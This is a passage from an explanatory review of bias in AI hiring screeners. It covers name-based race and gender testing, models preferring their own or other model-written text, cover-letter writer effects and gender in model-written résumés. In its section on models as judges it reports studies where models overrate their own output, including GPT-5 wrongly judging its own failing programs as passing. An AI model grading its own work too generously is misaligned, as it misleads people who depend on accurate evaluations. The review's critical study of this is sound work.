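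Random variation in a model's scores can also hide a small preference. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) compared two chat models with JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. When the models scored the same 572 CVs repeatedly from 0 to 100, JEV's scores typically varied by 0.5 points and GPT-6 Luna's, one of the chat models, by 4.1. JEV scored Black names 0.24 points higher than White names and women's names 0.16 higher than men's, and both gaps were statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna showed no significant gaps, but its scores varied too much to rule out gaps of that size. *AgentFairBench* also found small effects in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four combinations of model and prompt where names had a significant effect.

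The results are therefore compatible with a slight preference for Black and female names in many recent models, usually about a percentage point or less in callbacks when the prompt is short. The much larger gaps that Karvonen and Marks found come from older models and detailed prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't use detailed prompts, so their null result can't show whether current models would behave the same way when given them.

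### What a sound test needs

An employer should test the screener it uses, with the same company details, output format and cut-off. If the screener can't rate two applicants as tied, the test shouldn't allow ties. Each application should appear in every position equally often, and the test should compare applicants of different quality as well as identical ones. The applications should signal race and gender in more than one way, since a name may not affect a screener's results when a club listed on the application does.

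Each group also needs equally good applications. In a side test of reworded instructions, a flaw in how Vohra and Ravikiran assigned names put the Black names on weaker applications. Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and White names 3.43, which made the new wording seem to have produced a large bias. When they assigned the names evenly, the averages were 3.23 and 3.17.

Scoring the same applications repeatedly shows how much the results vary when race and gender stay the same. Ul Haq and colleagues scored every CV seven times and listed the five with the highest average score for each job. On average, a single run of GPT-6 Luna left about 30% of those CVs out of its top five. Adding a name or a demographic label pushed out between 24.5% and 50% of the original top five, which might look like severe bias without the repeated runs for comparison.

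The comparison with noise has to be fair. In an early draft, the researchers behind *AgentFairBench* compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for substantial bias. But six random numbers are naturally more spread out than two. If the noise follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, the expected ratio is

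$$\frac{\text{expected range of six}}{\text{expected range of two}}=\frac{2.53\,\sigma}{1.13\,\sigma}\approx 2.25$$

even without any bias, so nearly all of the apparent disparity was an error in the comparison.

Finally, the test has to be large enough for the gap that matters. If *d* is the share of discordant pairs and *g* is the true callback gap, a paired test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,d}{g^2}$$

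independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold. With 5.8% of pairs discordant, as for GPT-3.5-turbo in Gao and colleagues' test, a gap of 2 percentage points takes about 1,100 pairs and a gap of half a point about 18,000. Reusing the same few résumés doesn't provide that many independent pairs. Planting a gap of the relevant size in the data and checking that the analysis recovers it can show whether the sample is large enough in practice.

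## Whether models prefer their own writing to people's

A screening model can treat applicants' names equally and still favour an application because a model wrote it, perhaps the same model. Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own text over text of equal quality from another source. It is hard to measure because the texts must be equally good, and a model that chooses its own summary over an applicant's may be choosing the clearer one.

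Xu, Li and Jiang ran the first test of self-preference in hiring in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025, revised February 2026). They found that models overwhelmingly choose their own text over people's, but their evidence that the models do so because the text is their own is much weaker.

### Two summaries of one applicant

Xu and colleagues started with 2,245 résumés that jobseekers in 24 occupations had written before language models came into wide use. Each contained a summary, a short paragraph describing the applicant's experience and aims. The researchers removed each summary, gave the rest of the résumé to nine models, and asked each model for a new summary of 30 to 80 words.

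Each model then acted as the screener. It compared two summaries of the same applicant, one written by the model and one by the applicant, and had to choose whether candidate A or candidate B had the stronger résumé. The researchers randomised the order to balance out position bias. The screener didn't see the rest of the résumé or a job description, and it couldn't choose a tie.

An employer's screener would normally read the whole résumé alongside the job advertisement. The summary is a small part of that text, so who wrote it would probably matter less than in this test.

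### What a bias of 82% means

Xu and colleagues use two measures of bias, both borrowed from research on fairness between groups of people. The first, statistical parity, is the difference between two selection rates:

$$\text{raw gap}=P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{own text})-P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{person's text}).$$

The screener chooses one summary from each pair, so the two rates add up to 1. If it chooses the model's own text with probability *p*, the gap is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A gap of 82 points therefore means the screener chooses the model's text 91 times in 100 and the person's 9 times.

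The second measure, equal opportunity, counts only the summaries that deserve to win:

$$\text{gap at equal quality}=P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{own text, better})-P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{person's text, better}).$$

Suppose the screener picks the model's summary in 95 of the 100 pairs where people prefer it. In another 100 pairs, people prefer the person's summary, but the screener picks it in only 35. The gap is 60 percentage points. A screener that always picked the summary people preferred would have a gap of zero, even if people usually preferred its own summaries.

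Quality can't be observed directly, so Xu and colleagues mainly estimate this second gap with a regression that adjusts for measurable features of the text. For GPT-4o, the coefficient for its own text is 2.305, which gives odds of *e*<sup>2.305</sup>, or about 10 to 1. GPT-4o would therefore choose its own summary over a person's summary with the same features in about 91 of 100 pairs, again a gap of 82 points.

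The headline range of 67% to 82% gives adjusted gaps like this one for six leading models, which would choose their own text 83 to 91 times in 100. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a University of Maryland news page, understates the result by reporting that models chose their own text 67% to 82% of the time. The short version that Xu and colleagues published in October 2025 gives a range of 68% to 92%, which the later revision replaces.

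The gaps in the table below are in percentage points. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the models revised the applicant's own summary instead of writing a new one.

| Screener | Raw gap | Adjusted gap | Wins per 100 after adjustment | Adjusted gap, revised summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 91 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 89 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 89 | 46.9 |
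| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 86 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 84 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 83 | 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 64 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 56 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | 49 | −5.9 |

The smallest models show little or no preference. They may be less biased or just unable to tell the two summaries apart.

### The shortlist simulation

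Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists for the 24 occupations. In each run they entered five applicants twice, once with the applicant's own summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. That model, which was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, then picked four of the ten summaries. A model with no preference would pick two human-written summaries on average. They report that applicants who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in the automobile and agriculture categories.

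Xu and colleagues' figures, such as "60% more likely", are differences in percentage points. The graph they take them from shows the percentage for model-written summaries minus the percentage for people's, with zero meaning no preference. The advantage is therefore larger than the wording suggests, because "60% more likely" sounds like a ratio.

Xu and colleagues don't say whether these figures are percentages of places or of applicants. If they are percentages of places, a gap of 60 points means that model-written summaries take 80% of the shortlist, or 3.2 places to 0.8, four times as many. If they are percentages of applicants, the split is 3.5 to 0.5, or seven times as many. A gap of 23 points means 1.6 times as many if the percentages are of places and 1.8 times as many if they are of applicants. If 60% really were a ratio, the split would be only about 2.5 to 1.5.

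Even so, the preference is weaker here than in the head-to-head test, where the same three screeners had raw gaps of more than 95 points. This is probably because a shortlist compares different people, whose experience also counts.

### Did the summaries differ only in who wrote them?

The two summaries in a pair can contain very different facts, though Xu and colleagues regard them as equivalent because they describe the same applicant. In one example, the applicant asks for a customer service position and mentions an outgoing attitude and skill with network problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same person includes fluency in English and Twi, work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook, and a degree from Ohio State University. The screener sees only the summaries, and someone given only these two could reasonably prefer the second candidate.

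The summaries also differ in length. An earlier version of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that GPT-4o-mini's summaries were all 49 to 79 words long. Half of the applicants' had 50 words or fewer, and the shortest had three.

The regression adjusts for length, tone, pronouns and other aspects of style, and for how closely the summary resembles the rest of the résumé. The resemblance scores may capture some differences in content, but the regression has no variable for whether a summary mentions a degree or has grammatical mistakes. GPT-4o chose the applicant's summary in only 1.2% of pairs, or about 27 of 2,245, so its adjusted gap depends heavily on what was unusual about those 27.

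In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues tried to remove the difference in facts by asking each model to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing anything. The adjusted gaps shrank, but for the six leading models they were still 47 to 69 points, or 73 to 84 wins in 100. This is better evidence than the headline result because both summaries should contain the same information. It still doesn't separate self-preference from a preference for polished prose, because the researchers didn't test summaries improved by a careful human editor, which might have won just as often.

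The researchers also had 18 people judge the quality of the summaries. Each rater compared 30 pairs without knowing who had written what, with three raters for each of six match-ups. In the earlier version, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always chose their own summary over the applicant's, even when the raters thought the applicant's was at least as good. That is a gap of 100 points, but it is based on very few pairs. Since GPT-4o chooses its own text 98.8% of the time, there is about a 70% chance that it would do so in all 30 pairs (0.988<sup>30</sup>), whatever the raters thought. The tasks also differed, because the raters could open the full résumé and picked the summary that represented it better, while the models picked the stronger candidate.

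Differences in content can produce gaps this large on their own. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, had a model rewrite the introduction of each of 566 résumés from the same collection in several ways. One version mentioned practical use of AI, and another stressed communication and reliability without mentioning AI. GPT-4o preferred the first by 81 points on the same scale, although a model had written both. It also preferred the first by 79 points over a version that stressed checking AI's work.

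### Text by other models

When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each compared their own summaries with the other's, both usually chose DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own in 64 of 100 pairs, and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's in 70 of 100. GPT-4o's choices don't fit the idea that models favour text because it is their own. The two screeners seem to have similar preferences, or DeepSeek-V3's summaries may be better.

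The other two match-ups fit self-preference better. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own summaries over Llama 3.3 70B's in 84 of 100 pairs, while Llama chose DeepSeek-V3's in 53. GPT-4o chose its own over Llama's in about 73 of 100, while Llama chose GPT-4o's in 49. Llama's choices were close to an even split both times, so it may have had no clear preference.

After adjustment for style, only DeepSeek-V3 significantly favoured its own summaries, by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 18 points. When the models revised applicants' summaries instead of writing new ones, GPT-4o preferred the other two models' revisions to its own, by 21 and 25 points. In the example Xu and colleagues print, GPT-4o changes the applicant's wording less than the other two do, so the screening models may have preferred heavier rewriting.

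The human ratings provide almost no evidence here. In the February 2026 revision, Xu and colleagues report that Llama favoured its own text over GPT-4o's by 12.9 points at equal quality, with an interval from 12.4 to 13.4. That interval is implausibly narrow for 30 pairs. In another copy of the paper, they give an interval from −22 to 47 and no longer call the result significant.

A more direct test would have GPT-4o choose between an applicant's summary and one by DeepSeek-V3. If GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's text as often as it chose its own, its preference would be for model-written text in general. Laurito and colleagues (2025) argue that this broader preference exists, reporting in *AI–AI bias* that language models favour communications written by language models.

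If screening models favour their own text, applicants who use AI gain by guessing which model the employer uses, but if they favour model-written text in general, almost any good writer model will do. Applicants who write without AI lose out in either case. Comparisons among many writer models, which the next section covers, can help to tell the two cases apart.

### Self-recognition and a stricter control

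The idea that models favour text because it is theirs comes from research on models as judges. AI developers often use one model to grade the answers of others, and would get misleading results if it graded its own answers too generously. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked this generosity to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. Xu and colleagues recount that the study found some of this ability in GPT-4 and Llama 2, and that models with more of it favoured their own text more. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. Wataoka and colleagues proposed instead that judges favour text whose wording is predictable to them, which could also lead them to favour text by similar models.

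Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected a simpler cause. A model that gets a question wrong is often bad at judging answers to it. The model may choose its own wrong answer over a correct one because it can't tell which is right, and it might choose anyone else's wrong answer for the same reason.

Their control replaces the model's own answer with an answer from another model that also lost to the same rival. Let *s*(*a*, *r*) be the probability that the judge votes for answer *a* over a better answer *r*. If *o*<sub>own</sub> is the judge's own answer and *o*<sub>other</sub> the other model's, the excess that is due to self-preference is

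$$\Delta = s(o_{\text{own}},r)-s(o_{\text{other}},r).$$

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The gap was 23.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave its own wrong answers 65.4% and other models' about 42%.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies. They say in the introduction that judges' uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, but in the abstract that the results which remain significant cover 89.6% of the total. The table of results supports the introduction, because the average reduction across its 50 combinations of model and task, leaving out the news summaries, is 89.6%. This average isn't strictly a share, because some reductions exceed 100% where the judge slightly favoured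 other models' answers.

About half of the results remain significant, and the excess tends to increase with model size. On MMLU it rises from 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested to 19.3 for the 72B version, which Xu and colleagues also used as a screener. An extra 19.3 points in the win rate would be a gap of about 39 on their scale, because every win for one text is a loss for the other. So self-preference is probably real in some large models, but smaller than earlier tests suggested.

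The models' preference for their own writing disappeared when Roytburg and colleagues reran Panickssery and colleagues' test on news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less support than they gave other models' weaker summaries.

The control isn't perfect, since two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. It is also harder to apply to résumés, which have no correct answer. Researchers would need many cases in which people preferred the applicant's summary both to the screener's and to another model's. Xu and colleagues used no such control in their comparisons with human text.

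### Newer models and authorship labels

The screeners in Xu and colleagues' study all came out before 2025. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested some newer models on computer programs, where quality is easy to check. Twelve models judged whether programs would pass particular tests, and the researchers ran the programs to check those judgments. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

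GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so its ratio compares rare errors. Some of the bias may also arise because a model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program misunderstands it again when it judges one. In a test of whether answers followed instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve models were significantly biased. The bias was strongest when judges compared two answers directly, as they did in Xu and colleagues' test, but Pombal and colleagues didn't run GPT-5 or the Claude models in that format.

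In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them. GPT-5.5 rated its own sets 0.86 points higher than the others, but some models rated their own significantly lower. The average self-preference was 0.003 points (−0.05 to 0.06) after the researchers accounted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

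Labels had a much larger effect. In a second experiment, the researchers told the judge, sometimes falsely, that a set was its own or another language model's. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of the set's true source. For research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall rating but lowered the feasibility rating.

The story sets contained none of the models' own wording, so this study can't rule out a preference for a familiar style in résumés. It does show that what a judge is told about authorship can change its scores. An employer could introduce a similar bias by asking applicants whether they used AI and passing the answer to the screener. Chae and colleagues didn't test a label that named a human author, so the size and direction of that label's effect are unknown.

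### Rewording at equal competence

A screener can respond strongly to wording without favouring AI writing. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each candidate's résumé. One used plain bullet points, one was wordier, one was in paragraphs, one was polished in the style of AI, and one was jumbled as if software had extracted the text badly. An automatic check rejected versions that dropped required facts or added relevant skills.

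Six small models with public weights scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of two candidates for the same job. When the wording changed but the qualifications didn't, the result changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B identified the stronger candidate most often, in 78% of pairs, but its results still changed in 29.6% of cases.

Both candidates in a pair got the same kind of rewording, so these changes don't show that the models favour polished text. A shift from a tie to a narrow win also counts as a change. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the only model with a published breakdown, AI-style polish changed 40.4% of results and extraction errors changed 47.2%. Chen and Xiao don't report how often results change when a model scores the same text twice, so some of these changes may be random. Still, if screeners are this sensitive to wording,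 a model's summary could beat an applicant's for reasons unrelated to the model recognising its own work.

### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the preference. In the first, they told the screener to focus on quality and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the second, they took a majority vote of the screener and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which had shown little self-preference. The table gives the adjusted gap in points, and the last column shows the result if the two small models voted at random.

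| Screener | No remedy | Instruction | Vote | Vote with two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The instruction worked well for Llama, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 would still choose their own text about 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that self-recognition contributes to the bias. They didn't test an instruction that mentioned quality but not authorship, so it isn't clear which part of the instruction reduced the bias.

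The vote appears to work better, but adding two random voters would halve any preference. Suppose the screener chooses its own text with probability *p*. If it does, that text wins unless both coins go against it, which happens a quarter of the time. If it doesn't, the text wins only when both coins favour it, also a quarter of the time. The chance of winning is therefore

$$\tfrac{3}{4}p+\tfrac{1}{4}(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{p}{2},$$

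and the gap becomes

$$2\left(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{p}{2}\right)-1=\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1),$$

which is half of what it was.

The actual reductions were somewhat larger, at 60% to 71%. But the main screener decides the result only when the other two voters disagree, which would happen half the time if they voted by coin flip. If the two small models agreed on 60% to 71% of pairs, and backed each side about equally often, the gap would fall by that much. This is quite possible, since they belong to the same model family.

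A vote like this weakens deserved preferences as much as undeserved ones. If one screener picks the better-qualified of two applicants 90% of the time and the other two voters choose at random, the majority picks that applicant only 70% of the time. The smaller gap could therefore come from added noise just as easily as from reduced bias. Researchers would have to check whether the panel still recognises better applicants. Pombal and colleagues checked this in their instruction-following test, using a panel of five capable models from different families. The panel still showed some self-preference, but less than its members did individually, and its verdicts were at least as accurate.

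## What happens when every application is written by a model

When every applicant uses a language model, nobody gains an advantage just by using one. But their results may still depend on which model they use and what it writes about them. In two experiments from November 2026, models both wrote and screened the applications. One experiment varied which model wrote the applications, and the other varied the applicant's gender.

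### Eleven writers and nine screeners

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an applicant's score depends on which model writes the application. The study used ten job descriptions, from primary school teacher to chief financial officer, and real CVs from a public collection. For each job, the researchers used text similarity to choose 25 stronger and 25 weaker candidates. The weaker candidates still had some relevant background, because in early runs screeners rejected irrelevant CVs too easily for the test to be informative.

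Each of eleven writer models then wrote a cover letter for every candidate, 5,500 letters in all. The instructions asked for a persuasive letter of 350 to 400 words with no invented credentials, and every letter ended with the same gender-neutral name. Nine of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek and were hosted, meaning they ran on a company's servers. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on an applicant's laptop.

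The nine hosted models also acted as screeners. They scored each candidate from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, on the letter alone, and on both together, making each judgement four times. The CV-only condition took 18,000 evaluations (500 candidates × 9 models × 4 runs). The other two conditions had eleven letters per candidate and took 198,000 evaluations each, bringing the total for all three to 414,000.

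Each candidate's CV stayed the same while the letter changed, so a consistent difference between two writers' scores must come from their letters. The experiment included no letters written by people, so it can't show how applicants who write their own would do.

### The ranking of writer models

Pagan and colleagues measure a screener's preference for a writer by comparing each letter with the other letters for the same candidate. Let *s*<sub>e,j,c,w</sub> be the score that screener *e* gives candidate *c* for job *j* when model *w* wrote the letter, and let *s̄*<sub>e,j,c</sub> be the average over all eleven letters. The preference gap is the average difference across the 500 candidates:

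$$\Delta(e,w)=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{j,c}\left(s_{e,j,c,w}-\bar{s}_{e,j,c}\right).$$

A gap of +0.4 means the screener scores this writer's letters 0.4 points higher than the average letter for the same people.

When the screeners saw only the letters, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average gap, at +0.45 points, followed by GPT-4o-mini at +0.44 and Gemini 3 Flash at +0.36. GPT-5-mini had a gap of −0.12, although it is newer than GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of −0.19. The two laptop models did worst, with −0.26 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and −0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B. The screeners largely agreed about which writers were better, with an average correlation of 0.63 between their rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

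The gaps shrank once the screeners could also see the CV. The highest average fell from +0.45 to +0.12 (a tie between GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash), and GPT-4o-mini's average fell from +0.44 to −0.05. Agreement about the writers fell to 0.27, while agreement about the candidates stayed above 0.9. An advantage of 0.12 is about a twentieth of the 2.25-point difference between stronger and weaker candidates scored on their CVs alone. It is also small compared with the variation between repeated scores for the same application, which had an average standard deviation of up to 0.5 points.

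Pagan and colleagues also compared the writers in pairs, leaving out cases where a screener judged its own letters. With the CV visible, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each won 56% of these comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 47%. The two laptop models did worse than any hosted model, with DeepSeek-R1-8B winning 42% and Llama-3.1-8B 36%.

### Own letters or good letters?

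Pagan and colleagues' results can help show whether applicants gain from using the same model as the employer or just from using a model that writes well. With the CV visible, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters a boost of 0.22 points, the largest of any screener. But its letters also did well with the other screeners. The table compares each model's gap for its own letters with the average gap those letters received from the other eight screeners, calculated from the published averages.

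| Model | Gap for its own letters | Gap from the other eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | +0.09 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | +0.11 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.12 | 0.02 |

The other screeners share most of Gemini 3.5 Flash's apparent preference for its own letters, and more than half of GPT-5-mini's. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own letters. An applicant who correctly guessed which of these three models the employer used would gain at most about a tenth of a point beyond what the letter would gain from other screeners.

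Employers might want a screener whose scores depend little on who wrote the letter. To compare screeners that use the scale differently, Pagan and colleagues ranked each candidate's eleven letters by each screener's scores. For each screener, they averaged every writer's rank across candidates, then added up how far these averages were from the middle rank. The total is 0 for a screener with no consistent preferences and 30 for one that puts the writers in the same order every time.

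With the CV visible, the totals ranged from 6.3 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 14.9 for DeepSeek V3.2. But with only the letters visible, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest total, 11.2. An employer that tested screeners on letters alone could therefore reject the one that is most neutral in normal use. Rankings also don't measure the size of a difference, so a high total can come from many tiny preferences.

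### Stronger candidates who lose their place

A small change in score matters most to candidates near the cut-off. To measure this, Pagan and colleagues used each screener's CV-only scores to split the 50 candidates for a job into an upper and a lower half. They then gave everyone in the upper half a letter by one writer and everyone in the lower half a letter by another, and ranked the candidates again on CV and letter together. A candidate from the lower half could displace one from the upper half only with a strictly higher score.

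Some candidates changed places even when both halves used the same writer. On average, 8.2% of the stronger candidates lost their place. Pagan and colleagues attribute this to noise in the scores. The writer models had no information about the candidates beyond their CVs, so the letters couldn't add new facts, though they might have highlighted something the screener had overlooked. Commercial products can be inconsistent too. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation of two recruitment platforms, found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently across attempts.

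The worst combination was when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the stronger candidates' letters and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the weaker candidates' letters. This displaced another 7.3% of the stronger candidates, or 1.8 in 25. Including the displacement that happens anyway, about four of the 25 lost their place.

The 7.3% figure is the largest from 110 possible combinations, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. The arrangement is also extreme, since in a real pool some strong applicants would use the better writer and some weak ones the worse, which would partly cancel out the effects. But 7.3% is an average over nine screeners. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, the figure reached 12.8% in some combinations, or 3.2 candidates in 25.

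Pagan and colleagues say their estimates are almost certainly lower bounds, because applicants who use no AI should do even worse. Their evidence for this comes from other studies, including one by Xu and colleagues in which screeners saw only short summaries. The displacement test provides no evidence about applicants who use no AI. Among applicants who do use it, the estimate for the worst combination is closer to an upper bound than a lower one.

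### What the screeners reward

To study why screeners prefer some writers, Pagan and colleagues measured twenty features of each letter, including its length, readability, emotional tone and similarity to the advertisement. For each screener, they then used ridge regression to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the score. Ridge regression keeps estimates stable when features overlap, as word count and sentence count do.

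When the screeners saw only the letters, similarity to the advertisement mattered most. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity went with a score about 0.83 points higher, on average across the screeners. Readability came second at 0.30 points, although every writer's letters were hard to read, averaging between 6 and 21 on a 100-point scale. All nine screeners gave lower scores to letters with more paragraphs or an angrier tone.

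These estimates can account for much of GPT-4o-mini's success. Its letters were 0.59 standard deviations closer to the advertisement than the average letter, which would add about 0.49 points (0.59 × 0.83), and its actual gap was +0.44. GPT-4o-mini rewarded this similarity less than any other screener did, so its own screening preferences don't explain why its letters did well. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the least readable letters, which would lower their scores by about 0.34 points, but their longer words and more assertive tone offset some of that loss.

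However, the two strongest features may partly reflect the candidates. The researchers chose the stronger candidates because their CVs resembled the advertisement, so letters based on those CVs probably resemble it too. Almost every writer also wrote more readable letters for the stronger candidates. The regression appears to pool letters about different people, so some of the reward for similarity and readability may be a reward for better qualifications. The ranking of writers doesn't have this problem because it always compares letters about the same person.

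Pagan and colleagues also tested whether anything in a writer's text influences screeners beyond the measured features. After accounting for the job, the candidate and the screener's strictness, the features explained the remaining variation in scores almost as well as the writer's identity did (0.910 versus 0.911). Screeners therefore seem to respond to ordinary properties of the text, which an employer could monitor.

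But this check can't show which features matter, because the features also help to identify which model wrote the letter. GPT-5 used an average of 44 commas per letter, while no other model used more than 30. If screeners recognised GPT-5's letters in some other way and marked them down, the comma count could wrongly appear to be the reason. Researchers could test this by changing one feature at a time, for example by removing commas from a letter without altering its content.

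The choice of candidates limits how far the results generalize. None of them had applied for the job in question, whereas real applicants mostly choose jobs they think they suit. Even the stronger candidates' CVs averaged only about 4 out of 10, which meant relevant background but not enough specific experience. Pagan and colleagues didn't ask human recruiters whether these candidates were any good, and they expect the ranking of writers to change as developers update their models.

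### Unequal access to writing tools

Poorer applicants could be at a disadvantage if they have to use laptop models, which had weak results. Pagan and colleagues argue that people who can't pay for hosted models have to run small ones themselves. This seems unlikely to be true of many applicants, since several hosted chatbots have free versions that are much easier to use than a model on a laptop. The two laptop models were also probably far smaller than the hosted ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of hosting. It shows most clearly that very small models write less successful letters.

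Differences in whether people use AI at all are better documented. *Threat or opportunity?* (Elass and Profeta, 2024) reviews a Danish survey in which women were 20 percentage points less likely to use ChatGPT than men in the same occupation. The women faced more barriers to using it but didn't expect less benefit. A survey of students found a gap of 17.2 points, and the female students were also less skilled at writing prompts. *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report by Seo and Chung, lists several reasons for the gap, including women's lower confidence in their competence, a greater sense of the risks, and less time to learn because of care work.

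These figures cover general use of AI, so they don't show that women are less likely to use it for job applications. The surveys also date from 2024 or earlier. If the gap extends to applications, it would matter most where screeners favour model-written text. Women who do use a writer model may face another problem if it describes them differently from men.

### Gender in the writing and in the screening

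*Automating inequality?*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, examined both the writing and the screening of résumés. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and the researchers randomly assigned the gender stated in the prompt. That makes 60 résumés per occupation from each model. Antipov (2026), in the Russian technology news article *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, lists the models as Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3, GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2.

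In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) registered a plan to have models write and screen CVs in three versions, with the applicant described as a woman, as a man, or with no gender stated. The study appears to come from a project at Bocconi University in Milan.

A model that writes and then screens a résumé can disadvantage a woman twice. Let *S*(*t*, *g*) be the score for a résumé *t* whose applicant has the stated gender *g*. If *t*<sub>m</sub> is the résumé that a model writes for a man and *t*<sub>f</sub> the one it writes for a woman, the total difference splits into two parts:

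$$S(t_m,m)-S(t_f,f)=\underbrace{S(t_m,m)-S(t_f,m)}_{\text{wording}}+\underbrace{S(t_f,m)-S(t_f,f)}_{\text{stated gender}}.$$

The first part compares two texts under the same gender, and the second compares the same text under two genders. An ordinary paired test changes only the name, so it measures the second part but not the first.

Antipov reports that researchers found the models more often described women as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. Elass and Profeta had similarly found in 2024 that models emphasised professionalism and flexibility for men. After the researchers Antipov describes removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a program they had trained on the texts still identified the assigned gender 81% of the time. So deleting names wouldn't hide gender in model-written résumés.

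The difference between women's and men's screening scores depended on the occupation. Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold less than 10% of the jobs, and about 2.7% higher where they hold more than 80%. The average difference across all occupations was close to zero. In simulated hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. If half of the men passed, the women's pass rate would be about a tenth lower than the men's, but if only 10% of the men passed, it would be about half as high.

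The near-zero average differs from an earlier summary of the working paper by Elass and three Bocconi colleagues, which says that the models discriminate against women and that the bias grows when models both write and screen applications. The 2026 results support the narrower claim that women lose out in some occupations and men in others. The models changed between 2024 and 2026, which may explain the difference.

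In *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), SMC España's collection of expert reactions, Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says the pattern explains why earlier studies disagreed. The pattern fits some of those studies. Gaebler and colleagues found that models preferred women for teaching jobs, and Wang and Wu found the strongest bias against men in healthcare. But Karvonen and Marks used IT résumés, and every gender gap they found favoured women. The mix of occupations can therefore explain only part of the disagreement.

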